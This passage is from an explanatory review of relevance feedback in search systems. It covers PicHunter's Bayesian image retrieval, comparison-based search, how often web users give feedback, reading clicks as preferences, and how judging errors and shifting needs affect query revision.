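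Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, gives two conditions that together guarantee good enough splits. Each candidate is a complete pattern of yes and no answers, which is a reasonable way to represent an information need. The first condition is that, for some mix of questions, yes and no are about equally frequent in every candidate. The second is that the system can get from any question to any other in small steps, each of which changes the answer for only a few candidates. There must then be a question that divides the candidates nearly evenly, somewhere between one whose answer is yes for most of them and one whose answer is no for most. In the most favourable case, Nowak's theorem guarantees finding the right candidate among a million within 35 questions.

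With this method, one wrong answer permanently eliminates the target. The simplest repair is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. If 10% of answers are wrong, asking 20 questions seven times each takes 140 answers and still leaves about a 5% chance that at least one majority is wrong.

Nowak shows that it is better never to eliminate candidates. The system gives each candidate a weight and, after each answer, multiplies the weights of the candidates that fit by, say, 0.9 and the rest by 0.1. A wrong answer then makes the target nine times less likely relative to the candidates that fit that answer, and one correct answer to another question that separates the target from them undoes this. Under the same conditions as before, the number of answers needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is slower than the growth guaranteed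 for repeated questions.

The proof assumes that a person who answers the same question twice makes independent mistakes. This is a poor assumption for people, though a natural one for a noisy telephone line. An owner who thinks waterproof paint cures damp will accept the advertisement every time the system shows it. Asking different questions about the same need is probably more useful than repeating one, though the same misunderstanding may affect those answers too.

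### PicHunter's model of how people choose

Reweighting candidates in this way is *Bayesian updating*, in which the system starts with a probability for each possibility and revises it according to how well that possibility predicted the person's answer. PicHunter, an image search system from the 1990s, worked this way. *Target Testing and the PicHunter Bayesian Multimedia Retrieval System* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 1996) describes the method as refining the answer, whereas other feedback methods refine the query. PicHunter took no query. It showed four pictures, the person clicked on any that were close to the one they wanted, and it showed four more.

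After $k$ screens, the probability that picture $i$ is the target is proportional to

$$P(i)\prod_{j=1}^{k} P(a_j \mid i, D_j)$$

where $P(i)$ is its probability at the start, $D_j$ is the $j$th screen and $a_j$ is what the person clicked on there. Suppose three pictures are still possible, an eagle in the sky, a sailboat and a barn, each with probability 1/3. The next screen includes an aircraft in the sky, and the person selects it. If they would do that with probability 0.8 when looking for the eagle, 0.6 for the sailboat and 0.1 for the barn, the new probabilities are 0.53, 0.40 and 0.07.

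PicHunter got those three conditional probabilities from an explicit model of the user. It described each picture by 18 simple features: width, height, the shares of eleven colours, and measures of saturation, brightness, contrast and edges. For each picture on the screen, the model counted how many of the other three were further from the supposed target on each feature, with half a point for a tie. It then took a weighted average $V$ of the 18 counts and converted it into a probability of selection, $1/(1+e^{(M-V)/\sigma})$, where $M$ and $\sigma$ set the position and steepness of the curve. The curve never reaches 0 or 1, so an odd click can't eliminate the target. Cox and colleagues fitted the weights to people's recorded choices, which gave the most weight to the picture's height, followed by the amount of blue.

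The model did not cover cases where the person selected no pictures. In those cases, PicHunter ruled out the four pictures on the screen, since the person would have stopped if one had been the target, and left the other probabilities in the same proportions. The researchers chose this approach because three people in an informal experiment differed mainly in how often they selected nothing. When they did select pictures, their choices were strikingly similar.

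In the main test, people looked for randomly chosen pictures in a collection of 4,522, with the target visible beside the search window throughout:

| Who searched | Searches | Targets found | Average screens, successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the designers | 20 | 20 | 53 |
| A systems programmer | 24 | 19 | 57 |
| Eight secretaries | 11 | 6 | 75 |

Going through the collection at random would take about 565 screens on average, so PicHunter was a large improvement, but it got far less information from each screen than it could have. Picking one picture from 4,522 takes about 12 bits, and each screen allowed sixteen different selections, worth up to 4 bits. The first two people needed about 55 screens, so each screen yielded roughly 0.2 bits. Counting only the successful searches also overstates the system's performance, particularly for the secretaries, who failed to find almost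 half of their targets.

Cox and colleagues thought that the secretaries were often looking at things PicHunter didn't measure. One of them was searching for a flamingo and chose pictures with curves like the flamingo's neck, but none of the 18 features recorded curvature. The choices were sensible, but the system treated them as evidence about colour and brightness. The designer, who knew which features counted, had no failures. With a sample of ten people, this difference is only suggestive, but it fits the general point that the usefulness of an answer is limited by the model that interprets it.

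### Likely results or informative ones

PicHunter's first display rule was to show the four most likely pictures. In one search, the person selected an aircraft in the sky, and the next three screens contained nothing but aircraft in the sky. Cox and colleagues counted this as a fault, though it looked impressive given that the features did not represent objects such as aircraft. Someone looking for a picture of an eagle would probably have made the same selections and then had to look through many aircraft. At other times the display alternated between aircraft and sailboats, because the two groups had similar probabilities and the top four could all come from either one.

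Showing the results most likely to be relevant helps the person now, while showing the most informative ones improves later screens. Suppose someone types *jaguar*, and the system estimates a 60% probability that they want the animal, 25% the car and 15% the American football team. It has room for four results. If all four are about the animal, an average of 2.4 will be useful, but the person's answers will reveal only whether they want the animal, which is 0.97 bits of information. If two are about the animal, one about the car and one about the team, the average falls to 1.6, but the answers will reveal which of the three they want, which is 1.35 bits.

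Showing the likeliest results and learning the most from the user's answer don't always conflict. When the system shows one item at a time and no item has more than an even chance of being the target, the likeliest item is also the most informative. The two aims can conflict when the system shows a whole screen of results, because the likeliest ones tend to resemble one another, and later in a search, when the system can already predict most of the answers. Once the animal has a probability of 95%, showing four more general pages about it yields only 0.29 bits of information. Pages that contrast its diet with its habitat would probably yield more.

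Cox and colleagues proposed choosing the screen expected to reduce *entropy* the most, where entropy is the number of bits still needed to identify the target. Showing the target itself reduces entropy to zero, so the rule favours likely pictures, especially as the search nears the target. Cox, Miller and colleagues (2000), in *The Bayesian image retrieval system, PicHunter*, later set out the full theory alongside experiments on human judgement. Papathomas, Cox and colleagues (2001), in *Psychophysical experiments on the PicHunter image retrieval system*, tested the entropy rule with people, and the results agreed with earlier simulations.

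Later systems have tried to strike the balance in other ways. *Image Retrieval With A Bayesian Model Of Relevance Feedback* (Glowacka, Teh and Shawe-Taylor, 2016) proposes a system in which the person picks the closest of several images in each round, and the algorithm trades exploration against exploitation when it chooses the next set. Suditu and Fleuret (2016) made the trade-off adaptive in a large-scale system that they evaluated with users.

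Many current systems show the top results. In *A Comparative Demonstration of Relevance Feedback Methods for Image Retrieval*, Scotti, Vadicamo and colleagues recently put PicHunter's updating, Rocchio's formula and two other methods behind one interface, where a person can compare them on the same search. One of the other two methods trains a classifier to separate the relevant images from the rest and shows those furthest on the relevant side. It doesn't show the images near the boundary, for which the user's answers are hardest to predict. The other method scores every image and shows the highest-scoring ones.

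That choice is defensible when people look at only one or two more screens, since they may leave before the system can use anything it learns. But in a search that takes 50 screens, a few early screens that look worse could save a lot of work, if the person will put up with them.

### Asking which of two is closer

Ma and Ngo's video search had users make comparisons of this kind instead of answering yes or no. *Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features* (Chumbalov, Maystre and Grossglauser, 2019) uses the example of a friend's face to show why such comparisons are useful. Most people couldn't draw the face well enough to search with the drawing, but they can compare other faces with the one they remember.

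The main advantage of asking someone to compare two items is that both answers can be equally likely, since the person doesn't have to want either item. Early in a search, when the person would accept one item in ten, an error-free yes or no gives 0.47 bits on average, while a comparison that splits the candidates evenly gives a full bit. If one answer in ten is wrong in both cases, finding one item among a million takes at least 38 comparisons or 95 yes/no answers. Comparisons also avoid the question of how close is close enough, on which PicHunter's three subjects differed. Choosing among more items can give more information, up to 2 bits for four items and 3 bits for eight.

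People may make more mistakes on one kind of question than the other, though. If the two items are equally far from the target, the answer is random. Chumbalov and colleagues represent items as points in space, and in their model the chance of a mistake depends on how far the target is from the plane midway between the two items. The best plane passes through the centre of the region where the target probably is, at right angles to the direction in which the target's position is least certain. This divides the probability in half while keeping the target as far from the plane as possible.

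In a collection of a million items, a brute-force search for the best pair would check about 500 billion pairs. As a shortcut, the researchers calculate the ideal plane, draw a random point from the region where the target may be, and reflect the point across the plane. The system then shows the two real items nearest to the point and its reflection.

This model has a problem late in the search. When the remaining candidates are close together, all of them are near the plane, so the answers become almost random and progress slows. Chumbalov, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Interactive Search with a Scale-Free Comparison Oracle*, argue that people judge relative distance instead. If item $i$ is at distance $d_i$ from the target and item $j$ at distance $d_j$, the person picks $i$ with probability

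$$\frac{d_j^{\gamma}}{d_i^{\gamma} + d_j^{\gamma}}$$

where a larger $\gamma$ means more reliable choices. With $\gamma = 2$ and one item twice as far away as the other, the person picks the nearer one 80% of the time, whether the distances are 1 and 2 or 100 and 200. Telling two similar faces apart is then no harder than telling two very different ones apart, provided the target is correspondingly close.

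Under this assumption, a fixed number of answers is enough at any scale to decide whether to zoom in on a smaller region. The algorithm discards earlier answers at each stage and keeps only the current region. If it has zoomed in on the wrong place, later answers tend to show that the target lies outside, and it backs out to a region four times as wide. Chumbalov and colleagues proved that the expected distance to the target shrinks exponentially with the number of questions, even with mistakes. The model also did well against common alternatives on several sets of real comparisons. In a user study, people used it to search a database of face portraits, and the researchers consider the results to validate the model.

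All of this assumes that the person can hold a target in mind. Someone who remembers a face can say which of two portraits is closer to it, but the owner of the wet house can't compare two articles with a third they have never seen. Cox and colleagues recognised this limit in 1996. They expected a system that was good at finding one particular picture to be good at looser kinds of search too, but they hadn't tested that. They suggested keeping probabilities for sets of pictures instead of single ones when a person wants any picture of a certain kind, and gradually reducing the influence of older answers when a person's goal changes while they browse.

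## Getting people to give feedback

PicHunter's testers clicked through dozens of screens because they had agreed to take part in an experiment. People searching for their own purposes mostly give no explicit feedback, so even a method that can learn well from ten answers often won't help them.

### How often people use it

Some of the more favourable figures come from Okapi, an experimental library catalogue that could expand a query after a reader marked a book as relevant. Beaulieu (1997), in *Experiments on interfaces to support query expansion*, compared trials of three versions. The first added new words automatically and searched again. The second listed words from the relevant books for the reader to choose from. The third was a redesign of the second.

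| Version | Users who took up the offer | Of those searches, share that found more relevant items | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | about 33% | about 50% | about 17% |
| Picking terms | 11% | 31% | 3% |
| Picking terms, redesigned | 19.5% | 46% | 9% |

The last column is the product of the other two, and by that measure the automatic version helped about five times as many people as the first term-picking version. But these were separate trials, and having to pick words wasn't the only difference between them. The term-picking version also had a graphical interface modelled on a game board, and *The evaluation of iterative query expansion in an online library catalogue* lists the number, presentation and source of the suggested terms among the reasons it did worse. The redesign supports this, since uptake rose by more than three-quarters even though people still had to pick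 words.

Rates have mostly been lower on web search engines. The figures below come from logs, and all but the first are in *Query Reformulation*, a textbook chapter by Hearst (2009).

| Service | What it offered | How often people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Excite, 1997 | A "More Like This" link beside each result | 4.4% of sessions |
| AltaVista, published 2003 | Twelve suggested terms | 25% of sessions in which the person changed the query |
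| Dogpile, 2005 | Suggested searches | 8.4% of queries |
| PubMed, 2007 | Titles of related articles | 18.5% of sessions in which the person opened an abstract |
| Yahoo, published 2008 | Search suggestions | about 6% of the time |

The rates have different denominators, so they can't be ranked against each other. Only the Excite and PubMed features resemble relevance feedback on documents, because the user picks one item and gets others like it.

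The Excite figure comes from one day's log of 51,473 queries by 18,113 users, which Spink, Jansen and Ozmultu analysed in *Use of query reformulation and relevance feedback by Excite users* (2000). An earlier paper on the same log, *The Use of Relevance Feedback on the Web* (Jansen, Spink and Saracevic, 1999), reports that about 5% of queries came from feedback. That figure is too high because the log recorded both a click on "More Like This" and a press of the search button with an empty box as a query with no words. Both papers classify 946 of the 2,543 wordless queries as empty searches made by mistake. The remaining 1,597 are 3.1% of all queries, which is an upper limit because the researchers counted doubtful cases as feedback.

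AltaVista's figures are the most informative because they come from a controlled comparison on a live search engine. *Using Terminological Feedback For Web Search Refinement* (Anick, 2003) compared users who saw suggested terms with users who saw the ordinary page. Hearst reports that the groups had 8,006 and 7,857 users, assigned at random and followed for five days. People changed their query in 56% of sessions with suggestions and 53% of sessions without. A quarter of that 56% used a suggestion, which is about 14% of all sessions in that group. Because the share of sessions with a changed query rose by only three points, most of the suggestions people used seem to have replaced changes they would have typed themselves. The two groups were equally likely to eventually click on a result.

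Laboratory studies tend to give higher rates. Hearst describes a 2007 study by White and others in which 36 people used suggested queries 35.7% of the time on tasks with a known answer, about six times the Yahoo rate. She puts overall use of term suggestions at roughly 35% of the times they are offered, which is close to the laboratory result and probably too high for ordinary searching.

Hearst cites a 1998 study by Dennis and others in which participants preferred to skip the suggested refinements and go straight to the results. She takes this as a reason to show results immediately, with any search aids alongside.

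### Why most people don't answer

Excite's log is strong evidence that the effort of clicking isn't what keeps people from giving feedback, although effort is the usual explanation. The feedback link took one click, and Jansen and colleagues thought it no harder than normal web navigation. Yet Excite's users used it less than Boolean operators such as AND and OR, which are more complicated.

Deciding what to click on is harder. Hearst thinks this is probably the most important reason for low uptake, because people often struggle to judge relevance, particularly in a subject they don't know. The owner of the wet house can type a new query in a few seconds, but deciding whether an article on cement render is relevant means reading some of it and knowing something about damp.

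Dennis, McArthur and Bruza (1998), in *Searching the World Wide Web Made Easy?*, measured a related kind of effort by having people listen for repeated digits while they searched. The more repeats someone missed, the more the search was presumably occupying them. People missed fewer while choosing from suggested refinements than while reading document summaries, though their reaction times were about the same (1.82 and 1.89 seconds). The study didn't test marking documents, but anyone who marks a result has to read its summary first, so the finding fits Hearst's view that judging is the part that takes effort.

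Perhaps people don't give feedback because it doesn't seem to do anything. Spink and colleagues suggested that Excite's success rate was too low. They counted 63% of the feedback sessions as successful, generously assuming that anyone who used the link and then stopped had found something. In another 20%, the person went straight back to the previous query. A low success rate could explain why people gave up on the link after trying it, but it can't easily explain why about 96% of sessions never included a click on it, unless many of those users had tried it on an earlier day.

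AltaVista's log also suggests that people don't only use features that work. They kept using its suggestions even though these made no measurable difference to whether they clicked on a result. In the two weeks after the first measurement, 47% of those who had used a suggestion used one again, and the share of query-changing sessions that included one rose from 25% to 38%. People may have liked the suggestions because they saved typing, or because they could see what would happen. AltaVista showed the exact term it would add, and PubMed showed the titles of related articles, whereas people who clicked "More Like This" had to wait to see the results. The more predictable features had higher rates of use. However, PubMed's users were searching biomedical literature, where one good article often leads to another, and Hearst doubts that we can infer much about other kinds of search from its success.

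Some people may worry that a wrong answer will spoil a search that is going reasonably well. This worry mostly concerns negative marks, which a later section covers. It doesn't explain Excite's figures, because people used the link there only to get more of something they liked, and they could return to the previous query in one step if the results were bad.

A simpler possibility is that users don't give feedback because the results are already good enough. Two-thirds of Excite's users entered only one query. Hearst points out that relevance feedback mainly improves recall, which hardly matters to someone who needs one good page rather than every relevant document. *An Evaluation of Automatic Query Expansion in an Online Library Catalogue* (Hancock-Beaulieu and Walker, 1992) also found that uptake depended on what users intended and how effective the first search had been. This finding drew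 on user interviews and replayed searches as well as patterns in the logs.

Satisfaction can't be the whole explanation, though, because many people who hadn't found enough on the first page of results went to the next page instead of giving feedback. Spink and colleagues examined 191 Excite sessions with more than one query. Requests for the next page made up 46% of the queries in those sessions, and feedback made up 9%.

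Most of this evidence suggests that giving feedback is a separate task from searching. Marking a result interrupts the search, while reading the next page continues it. In a 2005 experiment, reported in *A Study of Factors Affecting the Utility of Implicit Relevance Feedback*, White, Ruthven and Jose gave people checkboxes for marking relevant items and observed that they generally forgot to use them. PubMed avoided the interruption because opening a related article tells the system something useful about a person's interests without a separate feedback step. Designers who want more feedback should probably look for actions like this one, which people take for their own reasons, before making the rating buttons bigger.

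### Watching what people do

The same experiment compared the checkboxes with a system that required no marking. The 48 participants, half of them inexperienced searchers, had up to 15 minutes for each task. For each of the top 30 web documents, the interface offered up to 14 pieces of text, such as the title, a summary and individual sentences. In the explicit version, people ticked the pieces they found relevant. In the implicit version, the system treated every piece they looked at as relevant. Both versions used the same method to suggest new query terms, and people chose which to add.

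The researchers wrote three versions of every task. A simple one asked how petrol prices had changed in the UK in recent years, and a complex one asked how and why they varied around the world. Participants then rated how effective each way of giving feedback was, from 1 (best) to 5:

| | Complex task | Moderate task | Simple task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking boxes | 2.94 | 2.68 | 2.44 |
| System watches | 2.04 | 2.41 | 2.66 |

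Usefulness ratings followed the same pattern. On complex tasks, people rarely found anything they considered completely relevant, so they had little to tick, but the implicit version could still learn from what they looked at. On simple tasks, they could tell more easily whether a document answered the question. Each score comes from only 16 people, and the difference on simple tasks is small. People also felt more in control when they ticked boxes, whatever the task.

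The amount of feedback differed far more than the ratings. Participants ticked about 2% to 3% of the available pieces of text, or 9 to 11 per search, and looked at 15% to 22%, or 64 to 90. The implicit system therefore received roughly six to ten times as much feedback, but people accepted about the same share of its leading suggestions (67%, compared with 65% to 69%). Each tick was evidently as useful as several glances, but glancing took no extra effort, and participants did it often enough to make up the difference.

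Reading time is another possible signal, but studies disagree about how reliable it is. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) cites studies from the 1990s which found that people spend longer on news stories that interest them, and a 2001 study by Claypool and others which found that reading time and scrolling predicted relevance in web browsing. In 2004, however, Kelly and Belkin found that reading time did not indicate relevance in retrieval, because it varied so much between people and between tasks. Four minutes on the render article could mean that it was useful, that it was badly written, or that the reader was interrupted. Combining signals seems to work better. Fox and others reported in 2005 that several measures together, including reading time and how the person left the results page, predicted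 the relevance of a result well.

### Reading clicks as comparisons

To learn what clicks mean, Joachims and colleagues recorded where people looked before they clicked. Cornell students used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The first phase produced usable eye-tracking data from 29 students and the second from 16. In the second phase, some students saw Google's normal ranking, some saw it with the top two results swapped, and others saw it in reverse order, but none suspected any manipulation.

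The design can separate a result's position from its quality. If people click on the top result because it is good, they should click there less when a worse result is put in that position. Joachims and colleagues found that clicks did reflect relevance, but with two biases. With *trust bias*, people clicked more on highly ranked links even when they had looked at a more relevant result lower down. With *quality-of-context bias*, whether people clicked on a result depended partly on how good the others were. For example, a mediocre article on damp may attract clicks when all the other results are advertisements, but none when a good guide to lime plaster appears beside it.

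A system that treats each click as positive feedback will partly learn to repeat its own ranking, because the top result gets clicks for its position and those clicks then keep it at the top.

Joachims and colleagues' remedy was to treat a click as a comparison. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, the system infers that they prefer the third to the first two. It doesn't infer that the third result is relevant, since that result may only be the best of a poor list. The trust bias favours higher results, so a person who skips them has chosen the lower one despite the bias. The researchers compared preferences inferred in this general way with relevance judgements collected separately for every results page, and found the preferences reasonably accurate on average. Amendola and colleagues' method, which moves document vectors after a click, relies on the same idea.

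Comparisons can also extend from one query to the next. Suppose the owner of the wet house searches for *damp stone wall*, clicks on nothing, tries *lime plaster damp* and opens an article. The system can infer that they would have preferred that article to the results of the first search. Joachims and colleagues found such inferences accurate too. They are valuable because they show what the first search failed to return, which clicks on its results could not.

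Many clicks reveal very little when read this way. Someone who clicks on the top result has skipped nothing above it, so the click gives no reason to change the order, and no strong reason to think the order is right. There are also fewer clicks than one might expect. The students made 0.9 clicks per query in the first phase and 0.8 in the second. That is still about thirty times the rate for Excite's users, who produced only about 0.03 feedback clicks per query, though the settings are very different.

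### Who answers, and when

People choose whether to give feedback, and their choice may depend on what they would have said. The few who answer may therefore not be typical, which makes low uptake a bigger problem. If a system collects feedback from 3% of its users, the lessons may not apply to everyone.

Suppose a service puts a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each result. A share $s$ of users are satisfied, a satisfied user presses a button with probability $a$, and a dissatisfied one does so with probability $b$. If everyone who presses a button is honest, the share of thumbs-up is

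$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

If 80% of users are satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied and 4% of the dissatisfied submit a rating, half of the ratings will be positive. If the dissatisfied mostly just leave, and only 0.25% of them submit a rating, 94% will be positive. The service is equally good in both cases. Collecting a million ratings instead of a thousand gives a more precise estimate of the share of ratings that are positive, but that share still differs from the share of users who are satisfied.

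Changes over time are safer to interpret, as long as $a$ and $b$ stay the same. Both may change if a redesign makes the buttons easier to find or if different people start using the service. One way to check is to ask a random sample of users, including those who would never have pressed anything, and compare their answers with the feedback that users volunteered.

People who give feedback may not differ much from those who don't. In the Excite log, those who used feedback typed queries averaging 2.0 words, compared with 2.2 for everyone else. Their sessions were longer, with a median of two queries instead of one, which Spink and colleagues took as a sign of persistence. But a click on the feedback link counted as a query, so almost anyone who used it had at least two. In the experiment by White and colleagues, experienced searchers were more comfortable with the checkboxes than inexperienced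 ones and accepted more of the suggested terms, about 70% compared with 64%, but they didn't tick more boxes.

The difference is starker but less certain for spelling corrections. Hearst cites a 2006 presentation in which Russell reported that 33% of the people who changed a two-word query did so by accepting the search engine's correction. In the same year, Hargittai watched searches by 100 people chosen to be statistically representative. None of the 37 who made a spelling or typing mistake in Google clicked on the correction. Hearst suggests that Hargittai's participants may have made their mistakes in longer queries, that a broader public may not use such aids, or that the group was too small. If the second explanation is right, a system that learned from accepted corrections would have little information about a large part of the public.

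There is better evidence that people give feedback at unusual moments. White and colleagues divided each search into nine equal periods and counted the feedback in each. Looking, which the implicit system used as feedback, peaked in the middle of the search. Ticking rose steeply towards the end, when there was little searching left to improve. The delay is understandable, because by then people had seen enough to know which documents were good. But the ticks recorded judgments people had reached after up to 15 minutes of reading, and feedback would have been most useful at the beginning.

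## Judging errors and changes of mind

People know least about a subject when they start searching, so their early judgements may be wrong, and what they want may change as they read. Suppose the owner of the wet house says yes to three articles on lime plaster and then to one on ventilation. They may have misread a title, or they may have learned enough about plaster and now want to know how to dry out the bedroom. The system gets the same yes in both cases, but it should discount the yes if it was a mistake and follow it if the owner's interest has changed.

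### How often people misjudge a document

In *Query exhaustivity, relevance feedback and search success*, Vakkari, Jones and colleagues (2004) compared searchers' judgements with official ones. Twenty-six students at City University, London, used Okapi, which was new to them, to search for documents on four TREC topics, such as ultraviolet damage to the eyes, with twenty minutes for each topic. For half of the students, the system took the 15 best words from the documents they marked relevant and searched again with all 15. The others could delete words from the list before the new search.

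The researchers scored each student's feedback by counting the documents that both the student and the official assessors considered relevant, then subtracting those that only the student did. A student who marks five documents as relevant, three of which the assessors accept, scores 3 − 2 = 1. A score of zero means that the assessors rejected half of the documents the student marked. The counts below of documents that only the student marked, and of documents the student overlooked, were calculated by subtraction from the published averages.

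| Average per search | Automatic expansion | Interactive expansion |
|---|---|---|
| First round: yeses the assessors shared | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| First round: yeses they did not share | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| First round: feedback score | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| First round: relevant documents overlooked | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Second round: feedback score | −0.2 | 0.2 |

By the assessors' standard, 45% of the yes judgements in the first round were wrong in the automatic group, and 36% in the interactive group. In the second round, about half were wrong in both groups. The score differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Gaps in the official judgements don't explain the errors, because a member of the research team read the documents that only a student had marked as relevant and found that very few were.

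The students were searching on someone else's topic, so it is reasonable to treat the assessors as the authority, but a person with wet walls is the only authority on what would help them. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, points out that tests seldom use judgements from the person who asked the question, because these are the hardest to get. Most rely on specialists, information professionals or bystanders such as students. These judges don't always agree. The first retrieval test on record, in the early 1950s, collapsed because two competing groups could not agree on which documents were relevant.

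Trained assessors also disagree about which documents are relevant. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, compared different assessors' judgements on the same TREC topics. One measure of agreement is *overlap*, the number of documents that both people call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. Overlap between pairs of assessors ranged from 42% to 49%. The same calculation on the students' first-round averages gives 47% for the automatic group and 45% for the interactive one. The comparison is loose because the two experiments chose documents for judgement differently, but it suggests that the students agreed with the assessors about as well as assessors agree with each other.

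Voorhees also found that changing the assessor hardly changed which retrieval systems ranked best. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), which repeats several studies of this kind on newer collections, traces similar findings back to Lesk and Salton in 1968. Disagreements largely average out over many topics, which helps a researcher comparing systems much more than a user whose next ten results depend on two yes judgments.

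### What influences a judgement

The order of results can change how people judge their relevance. Eisenberg and Barry (1988), in *Order effects*, asked people to score fifteen document descriptions for relevance to a query. They randomly assigned each person a list ordered from most to least relevant or the reverse. The order affected the scores, both on a scale from 1 to 7 and when people could choose any numbers. Huang and Wang (2004), in *The influence of document presentation order and number of documents judged*, found an order effect with sets of 15, 30, 45 and 60 documents, but none with 5 or 75.

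Xu and Wang (2008) considered the earlier evidence on order effects inconclusive and proposed three causes: people learn as they read, address different parts of their need in turn, and become less careful. In their experiment, the effect followed a curve along longer lists instead of rising or falling steadily, so a designer can't easily correct for it by adding a fixed amount to judgements lower down. Search engines also put the results they rate highest first, so an ordinary system never collects the judgements people would have made in another order.

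People's judgements also depend on how much of the document they see. In 1991, Janes had people judge documents in stages, giving them more information about each one every time, and their judgements shifted. Baskaya (2014), in *Simulating Search Sessions in Interactive Information Retrieval Evaluation*, cites 2009 work by Turpin and others in which poor summaries led people to make wrong decisions about the documents. A system could therefore reasonably give more weight to a yes from someone who has opened the document than to one from someone who has seen only its title.

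People may also be unable to give a clear yes or no. For example, an article on damp in brick houses might help the owner a little. *Ranking expansion terms using partial and ostensive evidence* (Ruthven, Lalmas and van Rijsbergen, 2002) cites a 1998 study by Spink and others that linked "partly relevant" answers to a poorly defined information need. In 2000, Vakkari found that people who understood their task less well gave more "partly relevant" answers. A run of such answers may therefore reflect the person's uncertainty as much as the documents, and would be a good reason not to change the query much.

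In *Incorporating user search behaviour into relevance feedback*, Ruthven, Lalmas and van Rijsbergen replaced the yes/no button with a slider that gave scores from 0 to 10, and counted a document with a score of 5 as half a relevant document. Their example uses the F4 term weight. In a collection of 100 documents, a word occurs in ten, including three of the seven that the person marked. If the person scores all seven at 1, the word's weight is 1.94. If they raise the scores of the three documents containing the word to 3, 5 and 7, its weight rises to 3.68, and if they raise all three to 10, it rises to 4.56. With yes/no marks, the weight would be 2.22 in every case.

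### What a wrong yes costs

Experiments suggest that feedback is still useful when 40% or 50% of the yeses are wrong, partly because the search also uses the person's query. In an ideal yes/no search, by contrast, one wrong answer in ten removes almost half of the information.

Vakkari and his co-authors compared the students' judgements with their queries. They divided each topic into *facets*, its separate aspects, and calculated the share that each query covered. The ultraviolet topic has two, the harm to the eyes and the sunlight that causes it, so a query of *cataracts* covers half of the topic. The researchers then split the searches at the median for feedback and for coverage, and rated the success of the first revised search from 1 to 3, relative to other searches on the same topic:

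| | Query covered fewer facets | Query covered more facets |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer feedback | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Better feedback | 1.5 | 2.4 |

Good judgement helped only when the query also covered the topic well. The researchers concluded that a thorough query partly makes up for weak feedback, but that good feedback doesn't make up for a thin query. The second claim is well supported, but the evidence for the first is a difference of only 0.1.

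Over the whole search, coverage was the best predictor of how many more relevant documents the students found, while feedback quality predicted almost nothing. Even coverage was a weak predictor. Coverage, feedback quality, the type of expansion and the number of rounds together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in success, a result that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

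Revising the query also reduced its coverage by an average of six percentage points, because both the system and the students removed some of the words the students had originally typed. Salton and Buckley's precaution of giving extra weight to the person's own words therefore seems sensible.

In *Simulating Simple and Fallible Relevance Feedback*, Baskaya, Keskustalo and Järvelin (2011) measured the effect of errors more directly by varying how often a simulated user was wrong. They used 41 TREC topics and a collection of 528,155 documents, which assessors had graded as highly, fairly, marginally or not relevant. Students wrote queries of one to three words. The simulated user looked at up to ten results and marked the first two that seemed at all relevant. From each marked document, the system took the five sentences most similar to the query, then added the 30 most distinctive words from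 all of these sentences to the query. The researchers ran every condition that involved chance 50 times and kept documents the user had already seen at their original ranks.

The most realistic simulated user followed the errors that Vakkari and Sormunen had observed in real searchers. It gave highly and fairly relevant documents the correct grade 80% of the time and always accepted them, but it also accepted half of the documents that were not relevant. Few of the first ten results were relevant, so roughly half of its yeses must have been mistaken after three-word queries, and about 60% after one-word queries. This is how much of the top twenty was relevant, counting even marginal documents:

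| | One-word queries | Two-word queries | Three-word queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.209 | 0.287 | 0.292 |
| Pseudo-relevance feedback | 0.212 | 0.309 | 0.326 |
| User who is always right | 0.243 | 0.334 | 0.339 |
| User with realistic errors | 0.242 | 0.336 | 0.340 |
| User who judges at random | 0.223 | 0.315 | 0.328 |

Realistic judging errors hardly reduced the gain from feedback. Even the user who judged at random kept between two-fifths and three-quarters of it. That user accepted three documents in four regardless of quality, and so usually marked two of the top three or four results. This is close to pseudo-relevance feedback, which has similar scores.

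The system limited the damage from a mistaken yes. It kept the original query and took only the sentences closest to it, so an irrelevant document could still supply useful words. There was also little to lose, because perfect feedback improved the score by less than 0.05. In the simulation by Amendola and others, where every click moved the query, near-random clicks did more harm than good. The harm from a mistake therefore seems to depend heavily on how far one yes can move the query.

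These simulated mistakes were also independent. The simulation didn't include repeated mistakes from a single false belief, such as the owner's faith in waterproof paint, which are probably more harmful because they all move the query in the same direction.

Misjudgement can also harm searches that don't use relevance feedback. Baskaya describes a 2013 simulation of whole sessions of this kind, each with several queries. Simulated searchers who misjudged summaries and documents, and varied in how far down the results they read, achieved only 28% to 44% of what ideal searchers did. The experiment combined errors of judgement with early stopping, so it doesn't show the effect of either alone. But someone who passes over a good article loses it immediately, whereas wrongly marking an article as relevant affects only the next list of results.

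### When the need itself changes

Some yeses look inconsistent because the person now wants something else. In 1989, Marcia Bates described ordinary searching as *berrypicking*, in which people collect useful pieces one at a time from different places, and what they read changes what they look for next. The owner might begin with stains on the wall, then read about cement render, then lime plaster, and then look for a builder. No single list of results would satisfy this search, even if the system ranked it perfectly.

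Rocchio's formula doesn't account for such changes. It averages all the wanted documents, so after a search that moves from render to plaster to builders, it produces a query for a mixture of the three. The earlier yeses were correct, and the owner would still call those articles relevant if asked, but doesn't need more like them.

In 1996, Campbell and van Rijsbergen proposed giving more weight to the documents a person has chosen most recently. They called their model *ostensive*, after the practice of explaining what you mean by pointing at examples. *The Ostensive Model of Developing Information-Needs* (Campbell, 2000) describes it in full. The system follows a person's path from one item to the next and uses trends in the items' content to predict what the person wants now. The person doesn't have to mark items as relevant, because moving to an item counts as evidence. Campbell developed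 the model from intuition and informal observation of searchers, so its assumption that recent choices are better evidence of current needs should be tested.

Ruthven and colleagues turned the idea into a weight for words. If $r_{jt}$ is the number of documents marked relevant in round $j$ that contain word $t$, and $R_j$ is the number marked in that round altogether, the weight is

$$\frac{\sum_j j\,r_{jt}}{\sum_j j\,R_j}$$

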